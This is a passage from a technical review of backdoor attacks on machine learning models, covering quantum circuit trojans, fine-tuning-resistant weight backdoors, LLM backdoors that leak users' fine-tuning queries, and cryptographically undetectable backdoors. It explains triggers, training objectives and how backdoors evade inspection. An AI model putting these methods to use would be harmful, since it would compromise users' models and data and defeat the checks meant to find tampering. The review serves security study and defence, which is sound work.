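QTrojan adds one rotation before the encoding layer and two after it. With a normal configuration file, these gates have no effect. A few lines in the configuration file trigger the backdoor by setting the gates' angles to π/2, 3π/2 and a value θ chosen by the attacker.

The qubit starts as |0⟩. The first added gate, RX(π/2), turns it into (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2, which lies on the axis of the encoding rotation. Encoding the number x then gives

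e^(ix) (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2

The input now affects only the overall phase, which no measurement can detect. The second added gate, RX(3π/2), completes a full turn and returns the qubit to |0⟩, apart from the phase. The last added gate, RY(θ), produces cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + sin(θ/2)|1⟩ for any value of x.

The table follows two different inputs through these steps, with θ = π/3:

| Stage | Probability of measuring 1, x = 0.3 | Probability of measuring 1, x = 1.2 |
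|---|---|---|
| Normal encoding, without the trigger | 8.7% | 86.9% |
| With the trigger, after the first added gate | 50% | 50% |
| After encoding | 50% | 50% |
| After the second added gate | 0% | 0% |
| After the third added gate | 25% | 25% |

Training cannot undo this because the user trains only the block that follows, which receives the same state for every input. No choice of angles can make that block respond differently to identical states.

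The attacker's control over the answer is less certain. The final state is the same as for an ordinary input of x = θ/2, so the answer depends on how the user's trained block classifies that input. An attacker who knew nothing about the user's data would therefore struggle to choose a θ that led to a particular class, although Chu and colleagues say that the attacker needs neither the training data nor a meaningful test set. The circuit would still give the same answer every time, but it might not be the one the attacker intended.

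Chu and colleagues tested the attack on a 16-qubit circuit with images of handwritten digits reduced to 4×4 pixels. They compared it with a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, which used one qubit as the trigger:

| Digits | Accuracy with no backdoor | Data poisoning: clean accuracy | Data poisoning: attack success | QTrojan: clean accuracy | QTrojan: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
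| 0 and 1 | 98.25% | 91.56% | 99.5% | 98.25% | 100% |
| 0 to 3 | 58.6% | 43% | 68.75% | 58.6% | 100% |

QTrojan's results follow almost directly from its design. Gates that do nothing cannot lower clean accuracy, and a circuit that receives identical states should produce identical outputs. The poisoned circuit had to learn both the digits and the backdoor, and was too small to learn both well. A few rounds of retraining on new data also greatly reduced its backdoor's success. The paper does not report this test for QTrojan, so its claim that the attack survives retraining rests on the design.

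The full attack adds 48 gates to the 16-qubit circuit, but smaller versions also worked. With two digits, one extra gate on one qubit was enough for 100% success. With four digits, success rose from 61.18% with one gate to 100% with four gates. The paper's text gives the one-gate result as 68.75% but describes it as lower than the data-poisoning result, which is true only of the 61.18% in its table.

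These experiments all ran in a simulator with a noise model. A real attacker would also need to tamper with the configuration file. Chu and colleagues assume that the compiler and the quantum computer are trustworthy but that an attacker can still edit the file, and they do not explain how the attacker would do so. Because the file controls the pulses, someone who can edit it might be able to spoil the results of circuits that have no backdoor.

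While the trigger is in the file, every input gets the same answer, so a user who ran several different images would soon notice. But each input needs a new compilation, so an attacker with good control of the file could turn the backdoor on for a single image.

In *Quantum Trojan Insertion* (2025), the attacker controls the compiler itself, which runs on a remote server, and can add gates before or after it translates the circuit. Someone who designed their own circuit would be just as exposed as someone who downloaded one. *A Survey on Security with Quantum Computing* (2026) warns that such changes are hard to identify because quantum results are already random. Small changes could pass for noise, though a complete loss of the input, as in QTrojan, should be obvious after enough runs.

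### A backdoor that appears after compilation

*QDoor* (2023), co-written by Chu and two of the other QTrojan researchers, describes another attack, which stores the backdoor in the trained angles and so is closer to a weight backdoor than an architectural one. The user can test the downloaded circuit thoroughly and find nothing, because the backdoor is dormant until compilation.

Quantum computers support only a few kinds of gate, so the compiler must rebuild the circuit from those. Two-qubit gates cause many of the errors, about 1.8% per gate on one IBM machine. If the errors were independent, a circuit with 32 of these gates would have a 56% chance of running without a two-qubit gate error, compared with 75% for a circuit with 16. Many users therefore choose approximate synthesis, which uses fewer gates but doesn't reproduce the original circuit exactly. The user sets the permitted difference,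 ε. In one example, raising ε from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻² halved the number of two-qubit gates from 32 to 16 and made the circuit more accurate on both machines tested.

QDoor exploits the difference between the original circuit, f, and its compiled version, f̂. The attacker trains the circuit to minimise

L(f(x), y) + λ Σ [α L(f(x_t), y) + β L(f̂(x_t), y_t)]

Here L measures the error, x is a normal input with correct label y, x_t is an input with the trigger, and y_t is the attacker's target. The first term trains the original circuit on its normal task. The second trains it to output the correct label even when the trigger is present, and the third trains the compiled circuit to output the target. The sum covers many possible compiled versions because the attacker does not know which one the user will get. The constants λ, α and β set the balance between these objectives.

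The researchers tested an 8-qubit circuit with one qubit as the trigger. According to the paper, they ran the compiled circuits on two IBM quantum computers, Melbourne and Cambridge. The table gives results for ε = 10⁻², with clean accuracy first and attack success second:

| Task | Original circuit | Compiled, Melbourne | Compiled, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes | 96.4%, 0% | 96.1%, 100% | 94.7%, 92.6% |
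| Digits, four classes | 64.4%, 0% | 57.4%, 68.6% | 51.3%, 62.7% |
| Clothing, two classes | 82.5%, 0% | 84.2%, 99.8% | 82.1%, 93.0% |
| Clothing, four classes | 63.8%, 0% | 58.2%, 78.6% | 47.9%, 81.1% |

The backdoor clearly became active after compilation, but the zeros for the original circuits are surprising. The four-class models misclassified about a third of ordinary images, so one would expect a few of those errors to match the attacker's target by chance.

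The attack also depends on the user's settings. On Melbourne, values of ε from 10⁻³ to 0.1 activated the backdoor with little loss of success. On the noisier Cambridge, only 10⁻² and 0.1 worked well. The paper suggests running a backdoor detector on the compiled circuit, but does not test this. An existing detector took less than five minutes to find an ordinary backdoor in an uncompiled circuit, so the check might be quick.

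Another version of QDoor ruins the circuit's accuracy. On Melbourne, accuracy on two digits fell to 0.8%, compared with 94.2% for a normal compiled circuit. Anyone who measured accuracy after compilation would notice.

The paper criticises QTrojan as easy to detect and reports that its clean accuracy on two digits is 0% before compilation. The 0% figure seems to leave out QTrojan's switch, since Chu and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy with a normal configuration file. Even with the trigger on, a circuit that always gives the same answer should get about half of a balanced two-class test right. A more convincing criticism is that QTrojan needs angle encoding. On a circuit that used amplitude encoding, which stores the data in the sizes of α, β and their equivalents for several qubits, QTrojan caused errors but could not force one answer.

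### Later attacks

Bhowmik, Humble and Thapliyal (2025), in *Quantum Properties Trojans (QuPTs) for Attacking Quantum Neural Networks*, also assume a victim who downloads a circuit and trains it. Their simplest attack inserts pairs of operations that cancel out on a noiseless machine. On a real machine, each operation adds noise, and 50 repetitions add a lot of it. A second version adds a qubit that turns the noise on when an attacker edits the configuration file. A third uses the same switch to apply Hadamard gates, which scramble the encoded data even on a noiseless machine.

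Bhowmik and colleagues tested the attacks on a classifier for the digits 0 and 1. With simulated noise from the IonQ Aria-1 quantum computer, accuracy fell from an already poor 65% to 57% under the noise attacks and to 50%, no better than guessing, under the Hadamard attack. They say that the attacks persist if the victim retrains the model, but their experiment did not test this because they added the malicious gates only after training.

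Two attacks from 2026 do not change the architecture. *HarmQ* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poisons the training data with a smooth wave spread across the whole image. A small patch, the usual trigger in classical attacks, largely disappears when software shrinks an image to fit on a few qubits. In the paper's tests, a standard patch attack succeeded 2.77% of the time, while HarmQ succeeded more than 98% of the time on every circuit. Chu and colleagues' data poisoning may have done better than the patch because it used a whole qubit as the trigger.

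HarmQ's other explanation is that a circuit's output is a sum of waves,

f(x) = Σ c_ω e^(iωx)

and that circuits with few layers can produce only low frequencies, ω. They should therefore learn a smooth trigger more easily than one with sharp edges. The four frequencies tested all worked almost equally well, so the experiment does not show where this limit lies.

In the other attack, Q-DIBA, a separate neural network creates a different trigger for each image, and the circuit learns to ignore triggers made for other images. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker trains the model for the user. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on digits and between 87% and 96% of the time on clothing.

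Fine-tuning on clean data weakened both attacks slowly. HarmQ's success rate fell from 99.95% to 84.82% after 15 passes through the data, and Q-DIBA's fell from 96.78% to 91.14% after 20. These results suggest that poisoned circuits are harder to clean than Chu and colleagues found. Retraining from random angles on clean data should still remove both backdoors, because the attacks store them only in the angles.

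Quantum circuits also solve optimisation problems, such as finding the lowest energy of a molecule. *Backdoor Threats in Variational Quantum Circuits* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes an attack on circuits used this way, hidden in their pretrained angles. The attack targets zero-noise extrapolation, which measures a result at several noise levels and estimates what it would be without noise. For example, if a circuit gives 0.80 at normal noise and 0.60 at double noise, a straight line through these points gives 1.00 at zero noise. If the attacker's angles shift the measurements slightly, to 0.78 and 0.64, the estimate drops to 0.92. Both measurements look plausible, but extrapolation magnifies the error. In the paper's attack, extrapolation errors were 1.68 to 11.7 times as large as normal.

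### Detecting backdoors from measurements

A classical detector can examine the numbers inside a network as it runs, but measuring a quantum circuit partway through disturbs the calculation. *QSentry* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the final measurements. It runs a set of inputs, records the average result for each qubit, and groups inputs with similar results. It flags the smallest group as suspicious if that group differs enough from the others.

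In simulations with the digits 1 and 7, QSentry was least effective against an attack modelled on QTrojan. Wang and colleagues report F1 scores of 71.4%, 80.6% and 88.5% for this attack at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The F1 score combines the share of backdoored inputs found with the share of warnings that are correct. At the 1% rate, the test set contained five backdoored inputs out of 1,000, and QSentry flagged nine inputs. The score of 71.4% matches QSentry finding all five and raising four false alarms.

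However, the attack in this test differs from the original QTrojan in that it adds different gates, uses amplitude encoding and affects only a few of the inputs. The original affects every input while its trigger is on, so there might be no small group of affected inputs to find. A user could detect the original attack more simply by noticing that all the answers are the same.

The published detection scores cover only poisoned models, so they do not show how often QSentry would flag a clean one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that QSentry needs many measurements, which would be slow on real hardware, and that attackers might design triggers to avoid it.

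### Conflicting assumptions about users

QTrojan and QDoor are both presented as threats to the "average user", but the two papers, which have three authors in common, describe that user differently. In QTrojan, the user downloads a circuit and trains it, while in QDoor the user downloads a circuit that is already trained, then compiles and runs it. The QDoor paper says that retraining would remove backdoors but "requires nontrivial domain expertise" to avoid a large loss of accuracy. If that is right, many of the non-experts in QTrojan would struggle with the training that the attack depends on. Neither paper cites evidence about users.

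The two accounts are partly compatible, since running a training program takes less skill than getting good results from it. But the attacks depend on different assumptions about users. QTrojan's ability to survive training matters only if people train the circuits they download, whereas QDoor would probably fail if they retrained from scratch.

Later papers make still other assumptions:

| Attack | What the user does | Where the experiments ran |
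|---|---|---|
| QTrojan | Downloads a circuit and trains it | Simulator with noise |
| QDoor | Downloads a trained circuit and compiles it | IBM quantum computers, according to the paper |
| QuPTs (Bhowmik and colleagues) | Downloads a circuit and trains it | Simulators with and without noise |
| HarmQ | Trains on data that the attacker has poisoned | Simulator |
| Q-DIBA | Lets the attacker train the circuit | Simulator |

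The HarmQ paper argues that data poisoning is the only realistic threat because users of cloud services cannot modify the circuits. The Q-DIBA paper, which shares some authors with HarmQ, says that the assumption of an attacker who controls training fits many practical cases. Both papers seem to base their assumptions about users on the attack they present rather than on evidence of how people work.

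Jiang and Chen, who both worked on QTrojan and QDoor, attribute reuse more specifically to the difficulty of training large circuits from random angles. The obstacle is barren plateaus, regions where small changes to the angles barely affect the result, so training has no direction to follow. Starting with angles from a similar problem can help. They conclude that people frequently adopt existing circuits or pretrained ones, but they give no figures. If they are right, users also have a reason to keep the supplier's angles, whereas the user in QTrojan takes only the architecture.

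The best evidence of reuse comes from software libraries. In *Mining Quantum Software Patterns in Open-Source Projects*, Ramalho and de Souza (2026) catalogued ready-made components in the quantum programming frameworks PennyLane (68 components), Qiskit (86) and Classiq (60). PennyLane's components include data-encoding layers and circuits for quantum neural networks. They then used a language-matching tool to look for similar components in 985 notebooks (documents that mix code and text) from 80 open-source projects. Of the 24 types of component they had identified in the frameworks, 22 appeared in the notebooks.

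People therefore do build on others' circuit designs, but as with classical models, the supplier is often the maintainer of a well-known library. The study did not look for circuits downloaded from strangers, and its matches do not show whether a developer could have designed the component without help.

*Software Engineering for Quantum Programming* (2022), a study of quantum code repositories, found that they were used mainly for exercises or personal study. Most developers had contributed to only one repository. Beginners who copy a circuit to learn from it may resemble the user in QTrojan's threat model, but an attacker would gain little from a wrong answer in an exercise.

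The papers on QTrojan, QDoor and QuPTs assume that victims download circuits from "the internet" or "a repository", but none names a site where this happens. To learn how common it is, researchers could start by counting the trained and untrained quantum circuits on public hubs and their downloads. To find out whether anyone uses circuits the way QTrojan assumes, they would also have to ask the people who downloaded them whether they kept the angles or trained new ones.

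## Experiments with backdoored weights

The interviews and surveys suggest that most people who adapt a downloaded model keep its weights and fine-tune them. An attacker can target these users without changing the architecture if a backdoor in the weights survives fine-tuning. In Bober-Irizar and colleagues' tests, one weight backdoor faded gradually and another vanished after a single pass through the new data. Some newer backdoors last much longer, and a few are designed to steal the data the user trains on.

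### Why a backdoor can survive

A neural network is made up of many small units. A common type calculates

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the unit's input and w and b are numbers it has learned. If w·x + b is below zero, the unit outputs zero and has no effect on the rest of the network.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. When a unit is inactive, a small change to its weights leaves its output at zero, so their gradients are zero and training doesn't change them. An attacker can therefore hide a backdoor in units that respond only to the trigger, because the user's clean data never activates those units.

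Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies a silent unit's weights by

1 − 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.999999

After 10,000 steps the weights have shrunk by about 1% (0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.990). Halving them would take about 693,000 steps. These figures apply to plain gradient descent and to AdamW, a common training method for language models. The older Adam method rescales the decay along with the gradient, so with decay on, a weight that gets no gradient from the training loss could shrink to zero within the same 10,000 steps.

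### Why many backdoors fade

Few backdoors consist only of silent units. The network also recognises triggers with units that detect edges and colours, which the clean task needs too. Fine-tuning changes the weights of these shared units, so the backdoor's own units may no longer receive the signal they respond to. Many newer networks use a smoother activation function, GELU, which rarely outputs exactly zero, so even a nearly silent unit receives a small gradient.

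Users also tend to replace a model's final layers, because their task has different answers. An early experiment on road signs shows the effect of doing this. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise American signs but give wrong answers when a small sticker was present. The sticker cut its accuracy to 1.3%. Three groups of units in the layer that produces the final visual features were active only when the sticker was there.

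They then acted as a user adapting the network to Swedish signs. They froze the layers that extract visual features, so training could not change them, and trained new final layers from scratch.

| Starting network | Clean accuracy, Swedish signs | Triggered accuracy, Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoor | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoor with strengthened units | 68.3% | 45.1% |

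The backdoor survived but was much weaker. Its units were inactive during the new training, so the new layers could not learn how to use their signal. The sticker probably acted as a random disturbance instead of steering the network toward a particular answer. This would also explain why multiplying the units' input weights by 20 did more damage. The paper's summary reports a 25% drop in accuracy, which is the difference between 70.2% for the network without a backdoor and 45.1% for the strengthened version.

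This test was fairly easy for the attacker because freezing the feature layers protected the backdoor's units. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023), a later study of image models, acknowledges that fine-tuning the main part of the network may weaken its backdoors.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Langford and colleagues reset the weights of backdoored models and retrained them from scratch on clean data. The success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%, while their architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time.

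### TransTroj

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) describes TransTroj, an attack on image encoders. These networks turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers describing its content, and similar pictures have similar embeddings. The researchers looked for a trigger that would give any picture an embedding like that of the attacker's target, such as a dog.

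The attacker first downloads ten pictures of dogs and averages their embeddings to get a reference, r. The next step is to find a faint pattern, t, that moves the embeddings of unrelated pictures towards r. The pattern covers the whole picture but changes no pixel by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Finally, the attacker retrains the encoder on 50,000 unlabelled pictures to maximise the average of

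d(F̃(x + t), r) + λ d(F̃(x), F(x))

Here F is the original encoder, F̃ is the backdoored one, and d measures how similar two embeddings are. The first term ties the trigger to the target, and the second keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures close to the original ones. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A user who then fine-tunes the encoder to recognise dogs reinforces the backdoor. The user's own pictures of dogs train the model to output "dog" for embeddings near r, and any picture with the trigger has an embedding near r.

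Wang and colleagues tested three encoders on six tasks involving everyday objects, road signs and pet breeds. They fine-tuned all the weights for 20 passes through each dataset. They do not give the number of steps, but at 64 pictures per step it would range from about 1,160 for the smallest dataset to 15,600 for the largest. The table compares TransTroj's attack success rates after fine-tuning with those of two earlier attacks, BadEncoder and NeuBA:

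| Encoder | BadEncoder, range over six tasks | NeuBA, range over six tasks | TransTroj, range over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.0% to 81.3% | 2.9% to 13.7% | 98.7% to 100% |
| VGG-11 | 3.8% to 75.1% | 48.7% to 63.9% | 91.5% to 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1% to 0.4% | 56.3% to 82.0% | 99.4% to 100% |

In most cases, the backdoored model's clean accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of a model without the backdoor. VGG-11 and ViT-B/16 had the largest losses, about 3.5 points, when classifying pet breeds.

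A backdoor with a low success rate after fine-tuning may have faded, or it may never have worked well. BadEncoder's near-zero results on ViT-B/16 could mean that the attack did not suit that encoder. The evidence of fading is better for NeuBA, whose success rate on one task fell from 97.3% after two passes to 46.3% after twelve. But comparing NeuBA with TransTroj is not quite fair, because NeuBA's models started from a weaker baseline. For example, the clean ResNet-18 in the NeuBA tests identified 60.4% of pet breeds correctly, compared with 88.1% in the TransTroj tests.

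Some of TransTroj's success may also come from the trigger alone. Before adding the backdoor, the attacker designs the trigger to mislead the original encoder, and carefully chosen changes to an input often fool untampered networks, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The published tables do not include the trigger's success rate on a clean encoder, so they do not show how much the backdoored weights contribute.

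### Frozen encoders, adapters and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, but many users choose something cheaper. They can freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on top of it. They can also use an adapter such as LoRA, which freezes each original table of weights, W, and learns a small correction, BA:

W_new = W + BA

For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, B and A might together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million.

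With a frozen encoder, a picture with the trigger gets exactly the same embedding as before, so an encoder backdoor cannot fade. It can fail only if the new classifier links that embedding to a different answer. Wang and colleagues compared this case with full fine-tuning on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. CLIP can also classify pictures with no further training, which gives a figure for the backdoor before fine-tuning. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success:

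| Task | Before training | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.0%, 100% | 78.3%, 100% | 82.5%, 100% |
| Caltech 101 | 84.0%, 100% | 95.1%, 100% | 95.5%, 98.9% |
| Caltech 256 | 83.5%, 100% | 89.7%, 100% | 86.8%, 99.1% |

Full fine-tuning therefore did almost nothing to remove this backdoor, even though it was the only method that could change the encoder.

For adapters, there is evidence from language models. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that makes a model repeat queries from a user's fine-tuning data. The user trained the model for five passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 48, or about 520 steps.

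They scored each response by comparing it with the most similar real query:

match ratio = 2p / (q + r)

Here q and r are the lengths of the query and the response in tokens, and p is the number of tokens at the start that are identical. If both are 20 tokens long and the first five match, the ratio is 25%. An exact copy scores 100%. The table gives the best match in ten attempts, averaged over many prompts:

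| Base model | No backdoor | Backdoor, full fine-tuning | Backdoor, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4% | 63.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.8% | 81.5% | 72.0% |

LoRA made almost no difference to the attack on Qwen and weakened it somewhat on Llama. Additional full fine-tuning strengthened the attack: the match ratio rose with more passes through the data and levelled off after seven or eight. The backdoor relies on the model memorizing the user's data, which extra training increases. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the backdoored Qwen model scored the same as the clean one (71.3%).

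### Capturing data in the weights

A year earlier, *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) had shown that an attacker could prepare a model to store some of a user's training examples in its weights. The method, called a data trap, uses a unit that only a small share of examples can activate.

Suppose one example, x̂, activates the unit. Training then changes w by −ηg x̂ and b by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g measures how the unit's output affects the error. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x̂. For instance, if x̂ is a strip of three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and ηg is 4, then w changes by −0.8, −3.6 and −2.0 while b changes by −4. Dividing the three changes in w by −4 recovers the pixels.

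The stored example must then survive thousands of later training steps. The update that stores the example x̂ lowers the value of w·x + b by ηg(x̂·x + 1) for any later input x. If all inputs are zero or positive, the term in brackets is at least 1, so a large positive g keeps the unit inactive from then on. The unit receives no more gradient, so the example stays in its weights.

To make g positive, the attacker connects the trap so strongly to the output that an active trap pushes the model towards an arbitrary answer. This works if that answer is wrong, which happens about 90% of the time with ten possible answers and 99.9% of the time with a thousand. If it is right, the trap stays open and later examples usually spoil the first.

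Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from two widely used models, the image model ViT and the language model BERT. The pictures were greyscale but recognisable, and some of the questions were almost perfect. The attacker had to read the fine-tuned model's weights, which they can do if the user publishes the model on a hub.

An attacker who can only send inputs and see the outputs has a much harder task. Feng and Tramèr recovered a picture this way with fewer than 10,000 queries, but only from a small, simple network. Finding out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data is easier. Feng and Tramèr built a backdoor that reveals this with certainty for a record chosen in advance. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with the base model to make training records easier to identify, and tested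 this on CLIP and large language models.

The traps for ViT and BERT were fragile. Feng and Tramèr used fewer traps than the task had possible answers and reported only runs in which the model remained useful, arguing that a user whose training failed would try again with other settings. Even in those runs, the traps reduced accuracy. The ViT model reached 83% on Caltech 101, while Wang and colleagues' backdoored ViT reached 96%, although it was a different version of the model. The tests also covered only full fine-tuning. If the user froze the trap's weights, training could not write anything into them.

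### Recovering data through queries

Zhang and colleagues' attacker can recover queries from a user's fine-tuning data without seeing the fine-tuned model's weights. Before releasing the base model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data that starts with a given word, or by replying that there is none. After a user fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the user's queries instead of the attacker's.

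The attack recovers queries rather than answers. Zhang and colleagues consider queries more valuable because anyone who has them can get new answers from another model. In a medical or legal dataset, the queries could also contain private details.

The researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word in what they call practical settings. This rose to 94.9% for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, when the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with each. The higher figure required 200 responses for every query in the dataset, or about a million in total.

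The attack depends on how the user trains the model. The version of Hugging Face's training library that the researchers used calculates the error on both queries and answers by default, so the model learns to reproduce both. When they calculated the error on the answers alone, the best match for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63.5% to 14.3%, less than the 27.4% for a model without the backdoor. Changing this one setting stopped the attack in this test, although Zhang and colleagues say that none of the defences they examined was satisfactory. They report this result for only one model and one dataset.

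They had less success with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. It almost eliminated the leak but reduced accuracy on maths problems from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Users can add less noise to preserve accuracy, on the assumption that real attacks are weaker than the theoretical worst case. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe with an untrusted base model, because their backdoor leaked nearly as much as the theory allows.

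### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in Gu and colleagues' experiment had an unusually good idea of the user's task, since both networks classified road signs. TransTroj requires less knowledge of the task, but its target must be one of the task's classes, and the researchers chose targets they knew were included. A real attacker could guess that a general photo classifier will include dogs, but would have trouble guessing the categories a factory uses for its own parts, or finding pictures of them.

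An attacker can improve the chance of success by preparing several targets, each with its own trigger. Wang and colleagues put five target-trigger pairs in one encoder, and each attack succeeded at least 98.2% of the time on its intended task.

The TransTroj attacker also needs to alter the whole picture, which is easy when uploading a file but difficult when a camera takes the picture. A square patch, which is closer to a printable sticker, succeeded 68.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 but only 10.9% on Caltech 101 and 6.3% on Caltech 256.

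In the standard version of Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker has to guess how the user's queries begin. The researchers say their practical tests assume no prior knowledge of the user's data, but they built their list of opening words partly from Dolly, one of the two datasets they then tried to recover. The 50 most common words on the list covered 88.5% of the Dolly queries, while a list of 30 words from the other two sources covered 63.6%. Including Dolly probably made the results on that dataset somewhat too favourable to the attacker. However, a version of the backdoor that uses no opening words recovered 41.3% of the queries from Qwen2.5-7B, about as many as the standard version in a similar test (39.6%), so the attack does not depend on the list.

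The attacker must also find a model built on the malicious base. Many developers name their base model publicly. To detect the base when they don't, Zhang and colleagues added a second backdoor that makes the model give a fixed reply to a meaningless word. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B gave the reply in 99% of attempts and Llama3.1-8B in 81%, while models without this backdoor never did.

Sending enough queries could be harder. The practical tests collected 2,000 responses for each opening word that seemed to be in use, so a list of 50 words could require up to 100,000 nearly identical requests. A company that limits or monitors requests might notice them. If the user has published the fine-tuned model on a hub, though, the attacker can download it and run the same requests in private.

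## Theoretical limits on checking a model

When a test misses a backdoor, a better test might still find it. To rule out every better test, researchers use a method from cryptography: they prove that finding the backdoor would also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to do this for machine learning.

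"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for deciding on loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering small details, such as the last digits of the amount. Someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger faces much the same risk as the bank.

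A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has two main versions. In the first, the inspector can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In the second, the inspector has full access to the architecture and weights. The second guarantee is stronger because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, an inspector with the whole model can also run any test that needs only queries.

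### A backdoor that queries cannot find

The first construction uses digital signatures, which let computers check that a software update is genuine. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for verifying the signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient program can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given many signed ones.

The attacker starts with any model, h, and adds a verifier that holds the public key. The new model, h̃, treats each input as a message w, a single bit y and a block σ that could hold a signature:

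h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To force an output of 1 or −1, the attacker sets y to 0 or 1, signs the pair (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. In an ordinary input, the data in σ has almost no chance of being a valid signature.

The change can be tiny. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Storing a 512-bit signature and the bit y in the lowest bits of 513 of these values, about 0.3% of them, would change each by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

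More testing does not help tell the two models apart, because they differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, and finding such an input would mean forging a signature. Reading the model does not make forgery easier, since it reveals only the public key. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one, whereas anyone who learns of a sticker that fools a BadNets model can copy it.

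However, someone who examines the model itself may notice that it contains a verifier, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. They sketch a verifier built as a four-layer network that would look more like an ordinary trained model, but they could not prove it undetectable. The theorem therefore applies only to inspectors who rely on queries.

Later researchers adapted the idea to other models. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra extended the signature method to image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on a backdoor for language models. No efficient program can find an input that activates this backdoor, even with access to all the weights. An inspector might still recognise that a backdoor is present, so it is not fully undetectable.

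### A backdoor that full access cannot find

The full-access result covers a much narrower class of models. The main example uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through one layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a normal distribution and draws bᵢ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the final weights, wᵢ.

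The attacker first picks a secret key, k, and then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or another such half-integer. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. The table follows three features, each with a final weight of 1:

| Feature | gᵢ·x + bᵢ | gᵢ·k | Cosine before adding k | Cosine after adding k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
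| 1 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Total | | | 1.45 | −1.45 |

The total and the answer both change sign. This works for any final weights, as long as the original total is not too close to zero.

To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to tell the attacker's gᵢ from ordinary random draws. Any efficient method for this would solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, the max(0, ·) units described earlier. This construction assumes instead that finding a small hidden cluster in a large random network of points is hard, and its backdoor can push answers in only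 one direction.

In both constructions, the attacker uses the right training program on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the company ran the agreed program would not rule out a backdoor. The user would also have to supply the random numbers, get proof that the company drew them fairly, or have several independent servers generate them together. These remedies suit a user who knows which program should run and is only buying computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues say the problem is considerably harder when a non-expert user also relies on the company for expertise.

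The random-feature backdoor has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. A more basic problem is that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even more effectively than the key does. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports this problem and credits it to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The theorem still shows that tampering can be undetectable, but this particular tampering gives the attacker little advantage.

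### Persistence under further training

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any neural network immune to gradient descent, the standard training method. They place three copies of the network side by side and add a final unit that takes a majority vote:

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

Each vote is 0 or 1. Changing a single weight in one copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit's weights don't matter either, because the three copies normally agree. The gradient of every weight is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, whatever data or measure of error the user chooses. The new network computes the same function as the original, is about three times the size and has one extra layer.

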